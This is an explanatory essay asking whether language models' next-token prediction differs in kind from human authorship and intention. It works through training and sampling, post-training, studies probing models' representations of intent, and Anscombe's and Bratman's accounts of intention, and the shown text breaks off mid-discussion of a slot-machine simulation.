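# Whether next-token prediction differs in kind from human authorship and intention

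## What a language model does when it writes, and what a difference in kind would be

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Philosophers, linguists and AI researchers disagree about whether such a program can be the author of its text or mean anything by it, and much of the disagreement is about how to understand the word "predicting".

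A tenant writing to her landlord has typed, "The boiler has failed three times since October, and I", and she finishes the sentence with "would like you to replace it before Christmas". A language model given the same opening adds the same eight words. The landlord could not tell the two letters apart, but most people would probably say that the tenant asked for a new boiler, and many would deny that the model asked for anything. AI-written correspondence is no longer unusual. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a survey of 1,082 people in the United States, 20% of those who answered the question had used AI to write an email to someone, while 52% had not and would not consider it.

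The denial usually rests on how the words were produced. Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic in 2025 that AI systems write by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". Kelsey Piper quotes and attacks this line in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026). Philosophers have a more careful version. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* ties meaning to communicative intentions, roughly a speaker's intention that an audience grasp something by recognising that the speaker intends them to. It rejects proposals that deference to other speakers or relations among concepts could stand in for such intentions.

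On the other side, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, and they treat the sceptic who calls it "just an X" as an example of bad method. Another reply is that the tenant's brain also learned language largely by predicting what it would hear next, and perhaps her words came to her as predictions too, possibly of what someone like her would say. If so, prediction alone cannot separate the two letters.

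### From probabilities to text

A language model reads and produces text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. "Next-token prediction" means only that the model assigns a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary, given the text so far. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

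Training compares these numbers with what some existing text really contains. The penalty, or loss, at each position is

loss = −log p(actual next token)

If the text continues with "all", the loss is −log 0.44, or about 0.82 with natural logarithms. If it continues with "that", the loss is −log 0.08, or about 2.53. A model that gave the actual token a probability of 1 would incur no loss. The training program averages the loss over long stretches of text and slightly adjusts the network's weights, the strengths of its connections, to lower that average. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer is the token that actually comes next. When a human writer could reasonably have continued in several ways, the best a model can do is spread its probability over them in the right proportions. Entropy measures that spread, and it is low when the model gives nearly all the probability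 to one token.

To produce text from the model's predictions, separate software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling. In the textbook example, the word "the" has a probability of 0.77 after "So long and thanks for all". The software adds the drawn token to the text, and the model predicts again from the longer text. This repeats until the software draws a token that marks the end.

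The same network with the same prediction can produce a dull letter, a lively one or nonsense, depending on how the software draws each token. The University of Washington lecture slides *Large Language Models* illustrate this with the opening "The city of Paris is". Always taking the most probable token gives "the capital of France". Sampling from the full distribution can give "accordion Tuesday gravel", since the many rare tokens together have a fair amount of probability. Sampling only from the most probable tokens, which together make up 90% of the probability, gives "known for its stunning architecture". A setting called temperature has a similar effect by sharpening or flattening the distribution. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95.

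The slogan leaves out a difference between training and writing. During pretraining, the long first stage on existing text, the program scores the model's prediction, discards it and supplies the true next token before the model predicts again. The model always continues from words that someone else wrote. When it writes a letter, it continues from its own earlier output, so "would like you to" constrains whatever follows. A system that writes this way is bound by its earlier words, at least in this thin sense, whereas one can predict the tenant's letter without being bound by any of it.

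A model that has only been through pretraining is called a base model, and it tends to continue a request instead of answering it. In an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the example of an early GPT model that responded to the prompt "Translate to French: The small dog" with "The small dog crossed the road." Piper asked GPT-2, a base model, who was president in 1880 and told it to answer in iambic pentameter. It produced prose about a Mrs Taylor and an 1881 letter to her sister-in-law, all apparently invented.

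Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on example instructions with good responses, using the same next-token loss as before. They then have people or other models compare candidate replies, and adjust the network to favour the preferred replies.

Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Each token the model produces becomes input for the next prediction, so writing intermediate steps can help it reach a conclusion it would otherwise miss. The user may or may not see this reasoning.

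Activations are the numbers that a network computes internally while it processes text. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how researchers study them with sentence openings such as "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are" even though the nearest noun is singular. A simple classifier can often detect from the activations whether the subject is singular or plural. When researchers erased that information, the model got worse at choosing the verb, which is evidence that it had been using the information.

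### Four things that "it just predicts the next token" can describe

*How do people think AI works?* (2026) discusses a survey in which only 28% of respondents chose the answer that a chatbot guesses what words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 45% thought that it looks up the exact answer in a database. The slogan that a language model predicts the next word is more accurate than the database description, but people use it to make four separate claims that are not equally true.

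"Just predicting the next token" can describe the training task, and for a base model that description is correct, though "next token" makes the task sound more short-sighted than it is. The probability of a whole letter is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. The losses at all the positions therefore add up to minus the log of the letter's probability, so lowering the total loss raises the probability the model gives to the whole letter. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves a stronger result for recurrent neural networks, an older design. It shows that minimising next-token loss yields models whose longer continuations a test with limited computing power cannot distinguish from real text. For an assistant, "just" is wrong even as a description of training, because the preference stage scores replies by how much judges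 like them, not by whether they match an existing text.

"Next-token prediction" can describe the internal computation that the activations carry out between input and output. Used this way, the phrase suggests a table of which words tend to follow which. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, give one reason to doubt that picture, which is that models trained only on next tokens also compute features of the text that the immediate next token does not require. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues more generally that we can learn little from the training objective about how a model fulfils it. Millière and Buckner call the leap from the objective to a full description of the system the "redescription fallacy". To show that the computation is anything like thought,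 we would still need evidence about the computation or an argument about which level of explanation matters.

"Next-token prediction" can also describe the form of the output. A model emits one token at a time, both before and after post-training. A person types one character at a time too, but that doesn't mean she thinks in characters. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the comparison with a picture of a red flower, which still shows a flower even though it is stored as 1s and 0s. The analogy establishes that a simple format can carry rich content, but not whether a model's output does.

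Finally, a model's output can be an action as well as a guess about a text, which people overlook when they use the slogan to describe the output's role in the world. The tenant might read the eight words about the boiler as a draft and delete them, or a program might email them to the landlord on her behalf as a request. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that software around a model can treat its output as a command to search a database or run a program, and can feed the result back in as new text. GeneGPT, a model connected in this way to online genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Piper had no base model available for her article, so she asked Claude to find one and install it on her laptop, which it did within five minutes.

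Some disagreements can be resolved by keeping these facts separate. Piper writes that ChatGPT and Claude are not simply next-token predictors, and a reader objects below the article that every language model is one at every stage, since fine-tuning only changes the predictions. The reader is right about the form of the output, and Piper is right about the training and about what the output does once software acts on it. Neither point settles whether the model meant anything by the letter, because that requires a premise connecting one of these facts to what intending involves.

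### What would make the difference one of kind

Next-token prediction differs in kind from authorship if authorship or intention requires some property that the predicting system lacks because of how it works, and if more of the same ability would not supply that property.

A difference of degree fails the second condition. GPT-2 answers a question about 1880 with invented prose, and a later model answers it correctly. If such errors were all that kept a model from being an author, a better model would be one. The tenant's letter came from neurons and the model's from silicon chips, but this difference in material matters to authorship only if neurons supply something that authorship needs and chips cannot supply. Anyone who thinks they do needs to say what it is. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 essay that separates seven claims behind the phrase "stochastic parrot", observes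 that no demonstration of what a model can do could refute an appeal to a non-computational ingredient such as a soul. The phrase comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, who described a language model as stitching together linguistic forms without reference to meaning.

Claims of this kind have a long and discouraging history. In the seventeenth century, Descartes held that no machine could give an appropriately meaningful answer to whatever anyone said to it, "as the dullest of men can do". Millière and Buckner open with this passage and note that language models now converse on virtually any topic and reliably pass short Turing tests, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Descartes may still have been right that people have something machines lack, but he chose conversational performance as the sign of it, and that tends to improve as machines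 become more capable. A better candidate for a difference in kind has to be something a machine could lack even while giving good answers.

The claim that language models differ in kind from human authors needs more than assertion. Jurafsky and Martin remark in passing that language models, unlike the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, "don't have intentionality". Lin grants them considerable competence but likewise says that they lack unified beliefs or intentions. Either statement could be true, but testing it requires naming the property that models are supposed to lack. There would be no such difference if models turned out to have that property, or if people turned out to write without it.

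Five features are repeatedly proposed as the difference in kind, and the tenant seems to have all of them. She is aiming at an effect, a working boiler, and would stop writing if the landlord rang to say that a new one was on its way. She had also planned what to say, at least in outline. By the time she typed "and I", she had decided to ask for a replacement and not another repair. A system that draws its words one at a time may not have decided anything like this in advance.

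The tenant may also have deliberated in private, perhaps considering a threat to withhold the rent and then leaving it out, and the landlord sees only the resulting letter. People can disagree about whether a model's chain of thought or a pattern of its activations could be the counterpart of that private deliberation.

She also knows what she meant. If the landlord takes "it" to be the thermostat, she can correct him, and if someone changed "Christmas" to "Easter" before the letter went out, she would recognise that the word wasn't hers. A model can also explain a sentence when a user asks, but it might be interpreting its own text much as any other reader would.

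Lastly, she is accountable for what she writes. If the boiler has failed only twice, she has said something false and the landlord can hold it against her. Nobody treats a chatbot quite this way. Lin cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's misinformation and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could bear separate responsibility. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that withholding this standing from a model is society's decision, and partly a fact about society. If so, accountability might separate the tenant from the model without being a difference in kind as defined here, since the model would lack it because of how people treat it, not how it works.

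## Whether the training task settles what the trained system does

People who deny that a model meant anything by the boiler letter often appeal to its training. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers trained the model only to predict text.
2. A system does only what its developers trained it to do.
3. So the model only predicts text, and never means anything by it.

The conclusion depends on a further assumption, that whatever predicts text cannot also mean something by it. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, doubt this, because a mechanism could in principle use the meanings of words to predict them. They add that real parrots mimic sounds and don't predict words, so calling a model a "stochastic parrot" is a different criticism from calling it a "next-token predictor".

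*Taming AI Bots* (2023) gives a technical version of the argument, in which successful pretraining leaves the network with a representation of the text that is as informative as possible about the next token and as uninformative as possible about everything else, including what sentences mean. It concludes that "there is no meaning to be found in a pre-trained LLM". But even perfect training of this kind would discard only information that doesn't help predict the next token. The tenant's purpose does help, because someone who wants a new boiler will finish the sentence differently from someone who wants a rent reduction.

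### What post-training changes

ChatGPT and Claude were not trained only to predict text, because their developers also put them through post-training. In The Argument, Piper credits post-training with almost all the intelligent behaviour that users see. Piper adds that an assistant can write deliberately surprising but grammatical English when a user asks for it. A system that could only produce the most likely next token should not be able to do this, so Piper treats prediction as an ability the model can use rather than as what the model is.

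The reader who objected that assistants are still predictors adds that almost all the information in the model was there before post-training. The surprising text doesn't pose much difficulty for this reader, because a surprising sentence is the likely continuation once a user has asked for something surprising.

The problem is the word "prediction". When a base model in training predicts a token, its prediction is scored against an existing text. When an assistant gives "replace" a high probability in the boiler letter, it has no existing letter to match, so the probability is closer to a tendency to write "replace". Lin accordingly describes the result of post-training as a different policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that selects actions. One can still call this prediction, but then the word means only that the model assigns probabilities to tokens, and it is hard to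 see why that should prevent the model from meaning something.

Post-training adjusts the same weights that hold the base model's knowledge, rather than replacing the model. Lin gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that refused some political questions partly because of its post-training. Outside groups trained the published weights further and got a model that answered those questions and could still reason.

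A base model is indeed trained to predict the next token, so the argument depends on the premise that a system does only what its developers trained it to do.

### The levels argument

Scott Alexander disputes that premise in a February 2026 essay, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He describes the human brain as the product of several nested optimisation processes. The outermost, evolution, selected for survival and reproduction. The genome can't contain a person's native vocabulary or her mother's face, so people evolved ways to learn from experience.

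According to a theory called predictive coding, the most powerful of these is prediction. The brain constantly guesses its next sensory input, compares the guess with what arrives, and adjusts its connections to guess better. Someone who meets a tiger will predict the next few seconds better if she knows that tigers pounce, so this kind of learning builds a model of the world. Alexander compares AI companies to evolution and next-token prediction to predictive coding.

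Suppose someone is adding three and three. She has a brain because brains helped her ancestors reproduce, but she isn't thinking about reproduction. She may have learned addition partly because it helped her predict her teacher's next word after "three plus three is" (Alexander admits this is oversimplified), but now she is doing arithmetic, not predicting a teacher. A monk who vows celibacy even uses a brain that evolution optimised for reproduction to decide not to reproduce.

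Alexander concludes that calling a system "just a next-token predictor" confuses the process that shaped it with what it does, like calling people "just survival-and-reproduction machines". He concedes that the comparison is slightly off, because the closest human counterpart of next-token prediction is the brain's own predictive learning, while evolution corresponds to companies pursuing profit. He uses evolution anyway because readers already accept it.

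People are a counterexample to the general principle that the training task settles what the trained system does, and so refute it, but that doesn't show that language models are another counterexample. Alexander also describes research at Anthropic on how Claude predicts line breaks. The network tracks its position in the line along a helix in a six-dimensional space, and makes comparisons by rotating such curves. Nobody could have inferred this from the training objective. A sceptic can still accept it, because tracking characters in order to predict a line break is a form of prediction.

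The sceptic could fall back on a weaker principle, that training strongly influences what a system does. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) defends it, partly to discourage people from reading human traits into models. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) argues that the training method can itself cause failures, so that a model trained on many examples of a planning task can still fail at it. Both papers give good reasons to expect particular weaknesses in language models, but the strong influence of training doesn't imply that a system does only what it was trained to do.

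Another defence of the premise appeals to function, or what a thing is for. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a thing's function changes when people start optimising it for a new use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy after children played with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds. WD-40 was designed to displace water, and although many people use it as a lubricant, its makers apparently never reformulated the basic product for that use. The paper therefore counts WD-40 as still just a water displacer. It likens language models to Play-Doh because post-training optimises them for answering questions and giving advice. By the same reasoning, a base model that someone merely uses to write letters would seem to be more like WD-40.

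The argument from explanation also applies to base models. One model could be trained to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why only the baseball model can name the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s. To explain that, we have to describe what each model has learned.

### Why predicting authors rewards modelling them

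A language model may learn about the people who wrote its training text. This argument comes from Andreas (2022), *Language Models as Agent Models*. People's beliefs and desires lead them to form an intention to communicate something, and that intention produces their words. The model is trained only on the words, but whatever it can infer about the beliefs and aims behind them will improve its predictions.

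Andreas illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, A, another third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article is a list of propositions that its single author believes. The best prediction of what comes next is then a weighted average over the possible authors:

p(next | text so far) = Σ p(author | text so far) × p(next | author)

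Suppose the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, and that authors pick propositions at random from those they believe. An article opens with three propositions from A. An author who believes only B could not have written it, and an author who believes everything had a one in eight chance of picking from A three times. The odds are therefore 8 to 1 that the author believes only A, and the probability that the next proposition also comes from A is 17/18, or about 94%. A predictor that ignored the author would assign it a probability of 50%.

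Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles without labeling the authors. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's activations at an article's fifth token. When Andreas set the network's internal state to its average for articles by A authors, the network generated A propositions 89% of the time. It had learned to represent the type of author, and that representation controlled what it wrote.

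Andreas cites a similar result with real text, from a 2017 experiment in which researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single unit in the network predicted whether a rating was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and the researchers could make the network write favourable or hostile reviews by fixing that unit's value. It is less clear that the unit represented anybody's intention, because praise and complaint use different words and the unit might only have tracked the wording.

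### Representing an intention and having one

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, July 2026) controls for wording much more carefully. Kwon gave models messages in which someone shares something she has made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. Both versions of a message end in exactly the same words and differ only in an earlier clause, where she either mentions that she is proud of the birdhouse or asks the model to be blunt.

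Kwon wrote eight versions of each clause and applied them to 60 objects. Kwon then trained a simple classifier on the activations just before the model's reply, using seven of the wordings, and tested whether it could identify the sender's intent in the eighth. It was right every time in all six models Kwon tested, while a classifier given only the words scored 0.48, about chance. In two base models the score was 0.99, so post-training had not created the representation, as the reader who argued with Piper had claimed.

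The classifier also did well when the sender never stated a preference and the model had to infer it, scoring between 0.87 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 from the words alone. For example, someone whose birdhouse is a birthday present for her mother probably wants appreciation, while someone putting it in a portfolio probably wants scrutiny.

The models' replies often didn't fit the intent represented in their activations. Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest model in the study, respected a wish for recognition only 65% of the time and otherwise gave unrequested feedback. Three of the six models had a clear gap between activations and replies. Kwon could close most of it by adding a pattern closely tied to the represented intent to the activations, which raised Qwen2.5-3B's score to 98%. But the method was crude, and in one Qwen model it also cut criticism from 77% of replies to 7% when the sender had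 explicitly asked for it.

All of this concerns the sender's intention, which a model can represent without sharing. The landlord who reads the tenant's letter understands that she wants a new boiler, but he may not intend to buy one. Qwen's unwanted feedback shows that a model can represent an aim without acting on it.

The authors in the encyclopedia are a harder case, because there the representation does shape what the network writes. But an intention can shape a text without being the writer's own. Someone who forges a letter in the tenant's name might choose every word to express her wish for a boiler, while his own aim is to get her into trouble with the landlord. The forger at least has an aim of his own, whereas Andreas thinks the encyclopedia network as a whole is "clearly not" an agent with communicative intent, since it contradicts itself from one article to the next.

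The order of events also differs. The tenant wanted a boiler before she typed anything, whereas a base model, Andreas argues, starts with no commitment to any set of beliefs. Suppose it has produced "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and sampling then happens to yield "sentient". To continue plausibly, the model must now write as someone who believes that rutabagas are sentient, although it was not committed to such an author until that word was sampled. From then on, the effect on the text is much the same as if the belief had come first. An assistant probably differs less from the tenant in this respect, since post-training makes one kind of speaker much more likely from the start.

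### Whether people predict words too

Alexander also claims that people are predictors on the same levels as language models. The best-known evidence about words comes from a 2022 study of nine people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains and listened to a 30-minute podcast. Neuroscientists represented each word as a list of numbers and found that those numbers predicted brain activity up to 800 milliseconds before the listener heard the word, although nobody had asked the listeners to predict anything. When GPT-2 predicted the wrong word, brain activity before the actual word matched the word GPT-2 had predicted. Activity also rose about 400 milliseconds after an unexpected word began.

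The researchers also asked 50 other people to guess every word of the same podcast. They were right 28% of the time, whereas always guessing "the" would have scored 6%. The words people found easy to guess were largely the ones GPT-2 gave a high probability, with a correlation of 0.79.

A later paper in the journal eLife casts doubt on whether the brain signals before each word show that the brain anticipated it. When someone has just heard "Sherlock", their brain is responding to that word. Because "Holmes" so often follows, the numbers that represent "Holmes" carry information about "Sherlock". A statistical model can use those numbers to predict the brain's response to "Sherlock", even if the brain has not anticipated "Holmes".

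To test this, the researchers first found the same early signals in magnetic recordings of people listening to stories. They then replaced the brain data with the sound of the speech and ran the analysis again. The signals were still there, even though a sound recording can't predict upcoming words. They remained even after the researchers removed the part of each word's numbers that the previous word could account for. The same problem may affect GPT-2's wrong guesses, since GPT-2 computes them from the preceding words.

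The researchers don't deny that listeners predict. Reading times and brain responses after a word begins vary with how predictable the word was, although some psychologists think this reflects the effort of fitting an unexpected word into the sentence rather than prediction. It still seems likely that people predict words during comprehension, but the early signals are weaker evidence for this than they first appeared.

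Even secure evidence of this kind would be about listening. When the landlord speaks, the tenant may expect his next word and then hear whether she was right. When she writes, she has to choose the next word herself, with nothing to check it against. She can also be quite sure that the landlord is about to say "no" without saying it herself. In a base model, prediction and production are linked because software draws the text from the same probabilities that training scored as predictions. The tenant might have learned English through prediction without using prediction to choose the word "Christmas" when she writes. Models of speech production usually start from a message that the speaker wants to convey, and the idea that she writes by predicting what someone like her would say needs its own evidence.

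There is some evidence for Alexander's parity between people and models in learning and understanding language, but none yet in choosing words. The case against the premise doesn't depend on that parity. Evolution selected the tenant's ancestors for reproduction, but she wrote her letter about a boiler, and that is true whatever her brain does while she listens.

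## How intending to say something differs from predicting that it will be said

Before writing to her landlord, the tenant might tell a friend, "I'm going to ask for a new boiler, and he's going to say no." She uses "going to" in both halves, but the first states what she intends and the second what she expects.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe starts from this overlap in *Intention* (1957), where she defines "prediction" broadly enough to cover orders and expressions of intention as well as estimates of the future. In this sense the tenant makes two predictions, and only the one about her landlord is an estimate. Someone who objects that a language model merely predicts must therefore mean that it merely estimates.

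Intentions are easy to confuse with predictions because people usually expect to do what they intend. *Why Cognitivism?* (Levy, 2018) discusses Anscombe's example of someone who says "I'm just going to get up" and then doesn't. If a friend asks why not, it would be absurd to reply that the remark wasn't about the future. Some philosophers infer that intending to do something always involves believing that one will do it, and some even treat an intention as a belief that makes itself true. Levy doubts the inference because a speaker can imply such a belief without it being part of the intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes an apparent counterexample, in which a forgetful person intends to mail the bills on the way to work but doesn't believe it will happen.

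### The question "why?"

Anscombe separates intentions from estimates by asking "why?" If the friend asks why the tenant is going to request a new boiler, she will give a reason for doing it, perhaps that repairs never last, but if he asks why the landlord is going to refuse, she will give evidence, perhaps that the landlord refused her neighbour. For Anscombe, a prediction expresses an intention when the question "why?", meant as a request for a reason for acting, applies to it.

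Anscombe uses the same question to define intentional action. It doesn't apply if the tenant didn't know what she was doing, such as keeping her neighbour awake with her typing, or if her hand just twitched. It still applies if she answers "for no particular reason", which might be all she can say about why she wrote "would like you to" instead of "want you to". But Anscombe argues that if nobody ever had any other answer, there would be no intentional action.

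Anscombe adds that people know their own intentional actions without observation. The tenant can say "I'm writing to my landlord" without looking at the screen, while her friend has to look. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that this also rules out inference from evidence, so people don't form an intention by working out what they will probably do. Paul Grice complained that deciding would then be "licensed wishful thinking". Donald Davidson described a man who may be intentionally making ten carbon copies as he writes, although he knows only that he is trying. These objections make it doubtful that people always know what they are intentionally doing, but they don't affect the more modest point that the tenant doesn't decide what to ask for by collecting evidence about what she is likely to ask for.

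For a base model in training, the only available answer to "why?" is evidence. "Replace" is a likely next word because letters about broken boilers often continue that way. An assistant can answer with reasons for acting, but these might be the reasons that any other reader of the letter would give. The test only helps if we can tell the reasons someone acted on from reasons that somebody supplied later. Anscombe recognised the danger of explaining "reason for acting" and "action" in terms of each other. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* notes that she at first leaves the contrast between reasons and evidence undeveloped, apparently because it depends on a later discussion of reasons for acting. Asking "why?" sorts clear cases well, but it doesn't explain what enables a system to have reasons.

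### Plans, and words that nobody planned

Michael Bratman's account starts from the role of intentions in planning. Once the tenant has decided to ask for a replacement, she stops deliberating about whether to and normally won't reconsider unless something changes. Her decision gives her further problems to solve, such as finding the dates of the three failures. It also rules out asking for just another repair, because she can't consistently intend both. Her plan can be partial, so she may leave the deadline undecided until she reaches that part of the sentence.

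An estimate does none of this. While the tenant is undecided, she might estimate a 60% chance that she'll ask for a replacement and a 40% chance that she'll ask for a repair. The two estimates are consistent, and a friend who knows her well could make the same ones. Deciding is different from raising one of these estimates in response to evidence. She can decide even when she thinks neither option is better, which is one of Bratman's objections to the theory that an intention is a judgement about what is best.

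Software that draws a token from a model's probabilities also picks what comes next without finding out which option is best. For Bratman, though, picking an option only begins an intention, which must then guide what the person does and resist reconsideration. AI researchers adopted a similar idea. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites their 1990 definition of intention as "choice with commitment", and adds that agents need not intend every side effect they expect. The tenant may be almost certain that her letter will annoy the landlord, but she doesn't intend to annoy him, and if he is delighted instead, her plan hasn't failed. So predicting the effect of one's own words, even very confidently, is not the same as intending that effect.

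*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives some evidence about how firmly models hold to a choice. The researchers interrupted a model's written reasoning about moves on a grid, added a sentence in which the model seemed to double-check and find that its second-favourite move was correct, and made it choose at once. If the model had given the move it would otherwise have chosen a probability below 0.7 before the interruption, it always switched to the move in the added sentence. Even when that probability was at least 0.95, it switched 62.5% of the time.

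So the model's choices became more stable as it approached a decision, though not very stable. But the experiment isn't a clean test of commitment in Bratman's sense, because a committed person would also reconsider after checking again and finding a mistake. Nobody had checked anything here, but the model treated a sentence that the researchers had put in its reasoning as evidence about the grid.

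Bratman's account fits the tenant's decision to ask for a new boiler better than it fits her individual words. She probably didn't plan to write "would like you to" beforehand, yet she wrote it intentionally. Philosophers deal with such cases by distinguishing a prior intention, formed before acting, from an intention in action, which a person has while acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits this distinction to John Searle and illustrates it with waving an arm, which people can do intentionally without planning to. It also reports the objection that if intentions are plans, it is hard to see why every intentional action should involve an intention.

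A model that chose each word only when it reached that point in the sentence would lack a prior intention about its wording, but people often lack one too. Intention in action depends on whether anything like an aim guides the words as they come.

### The shopper's list and the detective's

Anscombe imagines a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists might match word for word. But if the man has "butter" on his list and comes home with margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and changing the word on his list would not correct it. If the detective wrote "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list, and he corrects it by altering the list, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

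A base model in training is in the detective's position. It makes little difference that the model guesses before the actual word and the detective writes his note after the purchase. A detective who wrote down each item just before the shopper reached for it would still have to correct his list when he got one wrong. If the model gives a high probability to "replace" where the existing letter has "repair", the training program changes the model, not the letter.

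When someone sends the model's text to the landlord, it is less obvious what would count as the list. Suppose the model gives "replace" a probability of 0.7 and "repair" 0.2, and the software draws "repair". The probabilities weren't mistaken, since they allowed for "repair", and the software worked as designed. The model's probabilities alone therefore don't serve as a shopper's list does.

The user's request is a better candidate for the standard by which to judge the model's text. If she asked for a letter demanding a new boiler and the model wrote one requesting a repair, the mistake is in the letter. In this respect the model resembles the shopper. But Anscombe points out that the shopper's list has the same relation to his purchases whether it expresses his own intention or is an order from his wife. So the model's letter can fail to meet the user's request even if the model has no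 intention of its own. Similarly, a thermostat changes a room's temperature to match its setting, but few people would say that it intends anything.

A plan in the model's chain of thought might be more like a list that the shopper wrote for himself. Suppose the plan is to mention three failures and the draft mentions two. If the model corrects the draft, the plan is serving as a standard for what it writes. If the model continues without correcting it, the plan looks more like a forecast that turned out wrong.

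Philosophers often describe Anscombe's contrast as a difference in "direction of fit". On this view, which Searle did most to popularise, beliefs are supposed to fit the world, while the world is supposed to fit desires and intentions. Kissine (2007), in *Direction of Fit*, finds the metaphor obscure when the belief is about the future. If I believe that it will rain tomorrow and you want it to, a dry day fails to match my belief in the same way that it fails to match your desire. Searle would reply that I can correct my belief, whereas you can't fix the mismatch by calling your desire mistaken. Kissine accepts that rational people respond to a mismatch this way, but thinks this doesn't explain how the two states differed beforehand.

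Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, goes further and calls direction of fit "a hopeless idea". The metaphor treats believing and intending as mirror images, but Frost argues that the way beliefs aim at truth and the way intentions aim at success differ in more than which of mind and world must match the other. Frost reads Anscombe as distinguishing mistakes in judgement from mistakes in performance. This reading suits language models better. The metaphor is unclear for forward-looking states such as next-token probabilities, but the training loss defines what counts as a mistake in training.

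Searle adds that an intention has to bring about its own fulfilment. If I intend to raise my arm and somebody lifts it with a rope and pulley, I haven't done what I intended. A model's probabilities help to bring about the next word only when it writes, not during pretraining. This causal role isn't enough for intention, but it means that a model trained to predict existing text now helps to produce the text it predicts.

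### Two boxes, a prize and a frog

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, use a puzzle to show what can go wrong here. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the two arrangements are equally likely. θ is the number of the box with the prize, and a is the number of the box that someone opens. An expert who knows θ always opens the right box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not θ. Before anyone opens a box, the model correctly gives each box a probability of 1/2.

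Suppose the expert opens box 1. The probability that the prize is there follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence:

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = P(a = 1 | θ = 1) P(θ = 1) / Σ P(a = 1 | θ) P(θ)

= (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

The model now assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1, correctly, because the expert would have opened that box only if the prize were there.

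Now suppose the model has to choose. It gives each box a probability of 1/2, and the software draws box 1 at random. If the model treats this choice as it treated the expert's, the same calculation gives a probability of 1 that the prize is in box 1. If the software had drawn box 2, the calculation would have given a probability of 1 for box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

The remedy is to treat the choice as an intervention, which means setting a variable oneself, so that its value is no longer evidence about what normally causes it. The notation for this is do(a). The expert's choice depended on θ, but the software's draw didn't, so it had the same probability, Q(a), wherever the prize was:

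P(θ | do(a)) = Q(a) P(θ) / Σ Q(a) P(θ′) = P(θ) = 1/2

The Q(a) terms cancel, so choosing doesn't change the model's uncertainty about where the prize is. The model learns the location only when it looks inside. In the paper's words, "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects".

The calculation requires knowing what causes what. If opening a box put the prize inside it, the model would be correct to assign that box a probability of 1 as soon as it had chosen to open it.

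The same applies to the tenant's letter. When the landlord reads that the boiler has failed three times, he gains some evidence that it has, because the tenant was there and he wasn't. The tenant gains no evidence by typing it, so if she was guessing at the number, she should be as unsure afterwards as before. Anscombe's claim that people don't know their own actions by observation is broader, but the two are related, because someone who treats her own choice as an observation can draw false conclusions from it.

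### What self-delusion looks like in a language model

A language model receives its own earlier words in the same form as anyone else's. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that has no information about who wrote a research paper and randomly guesses "Maxwell". At the next step, its input names Maxwell as the author. People who wrote such sentences in the training data often knew who the author was, so the model may infer that Maxwell really did write the paper and go on to elaborate. A similar accident of sampling committed Andreas's base model to the claim that rutabagas are sentient.

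Ortega and colleagues open their paper with an imagined conversation in which a customer asks an AI system what is on a fast-food menu. The system says cheeseburgers, the customer corrects it to tacos, and the system agrees. When the customer asks again, it says cheeseburgers, and after a second correction and agreement it says cheeseburgers once more. Ortega and colleagues attribute this to the system taking its own statement about cheeseburgers as evidence about the menu. The invented example illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often it occurs in real systems.

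The paper also simulates a model that has to find the best of five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model imitates an expert who would choose the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. It has these percentages but isn't told which machine is best.

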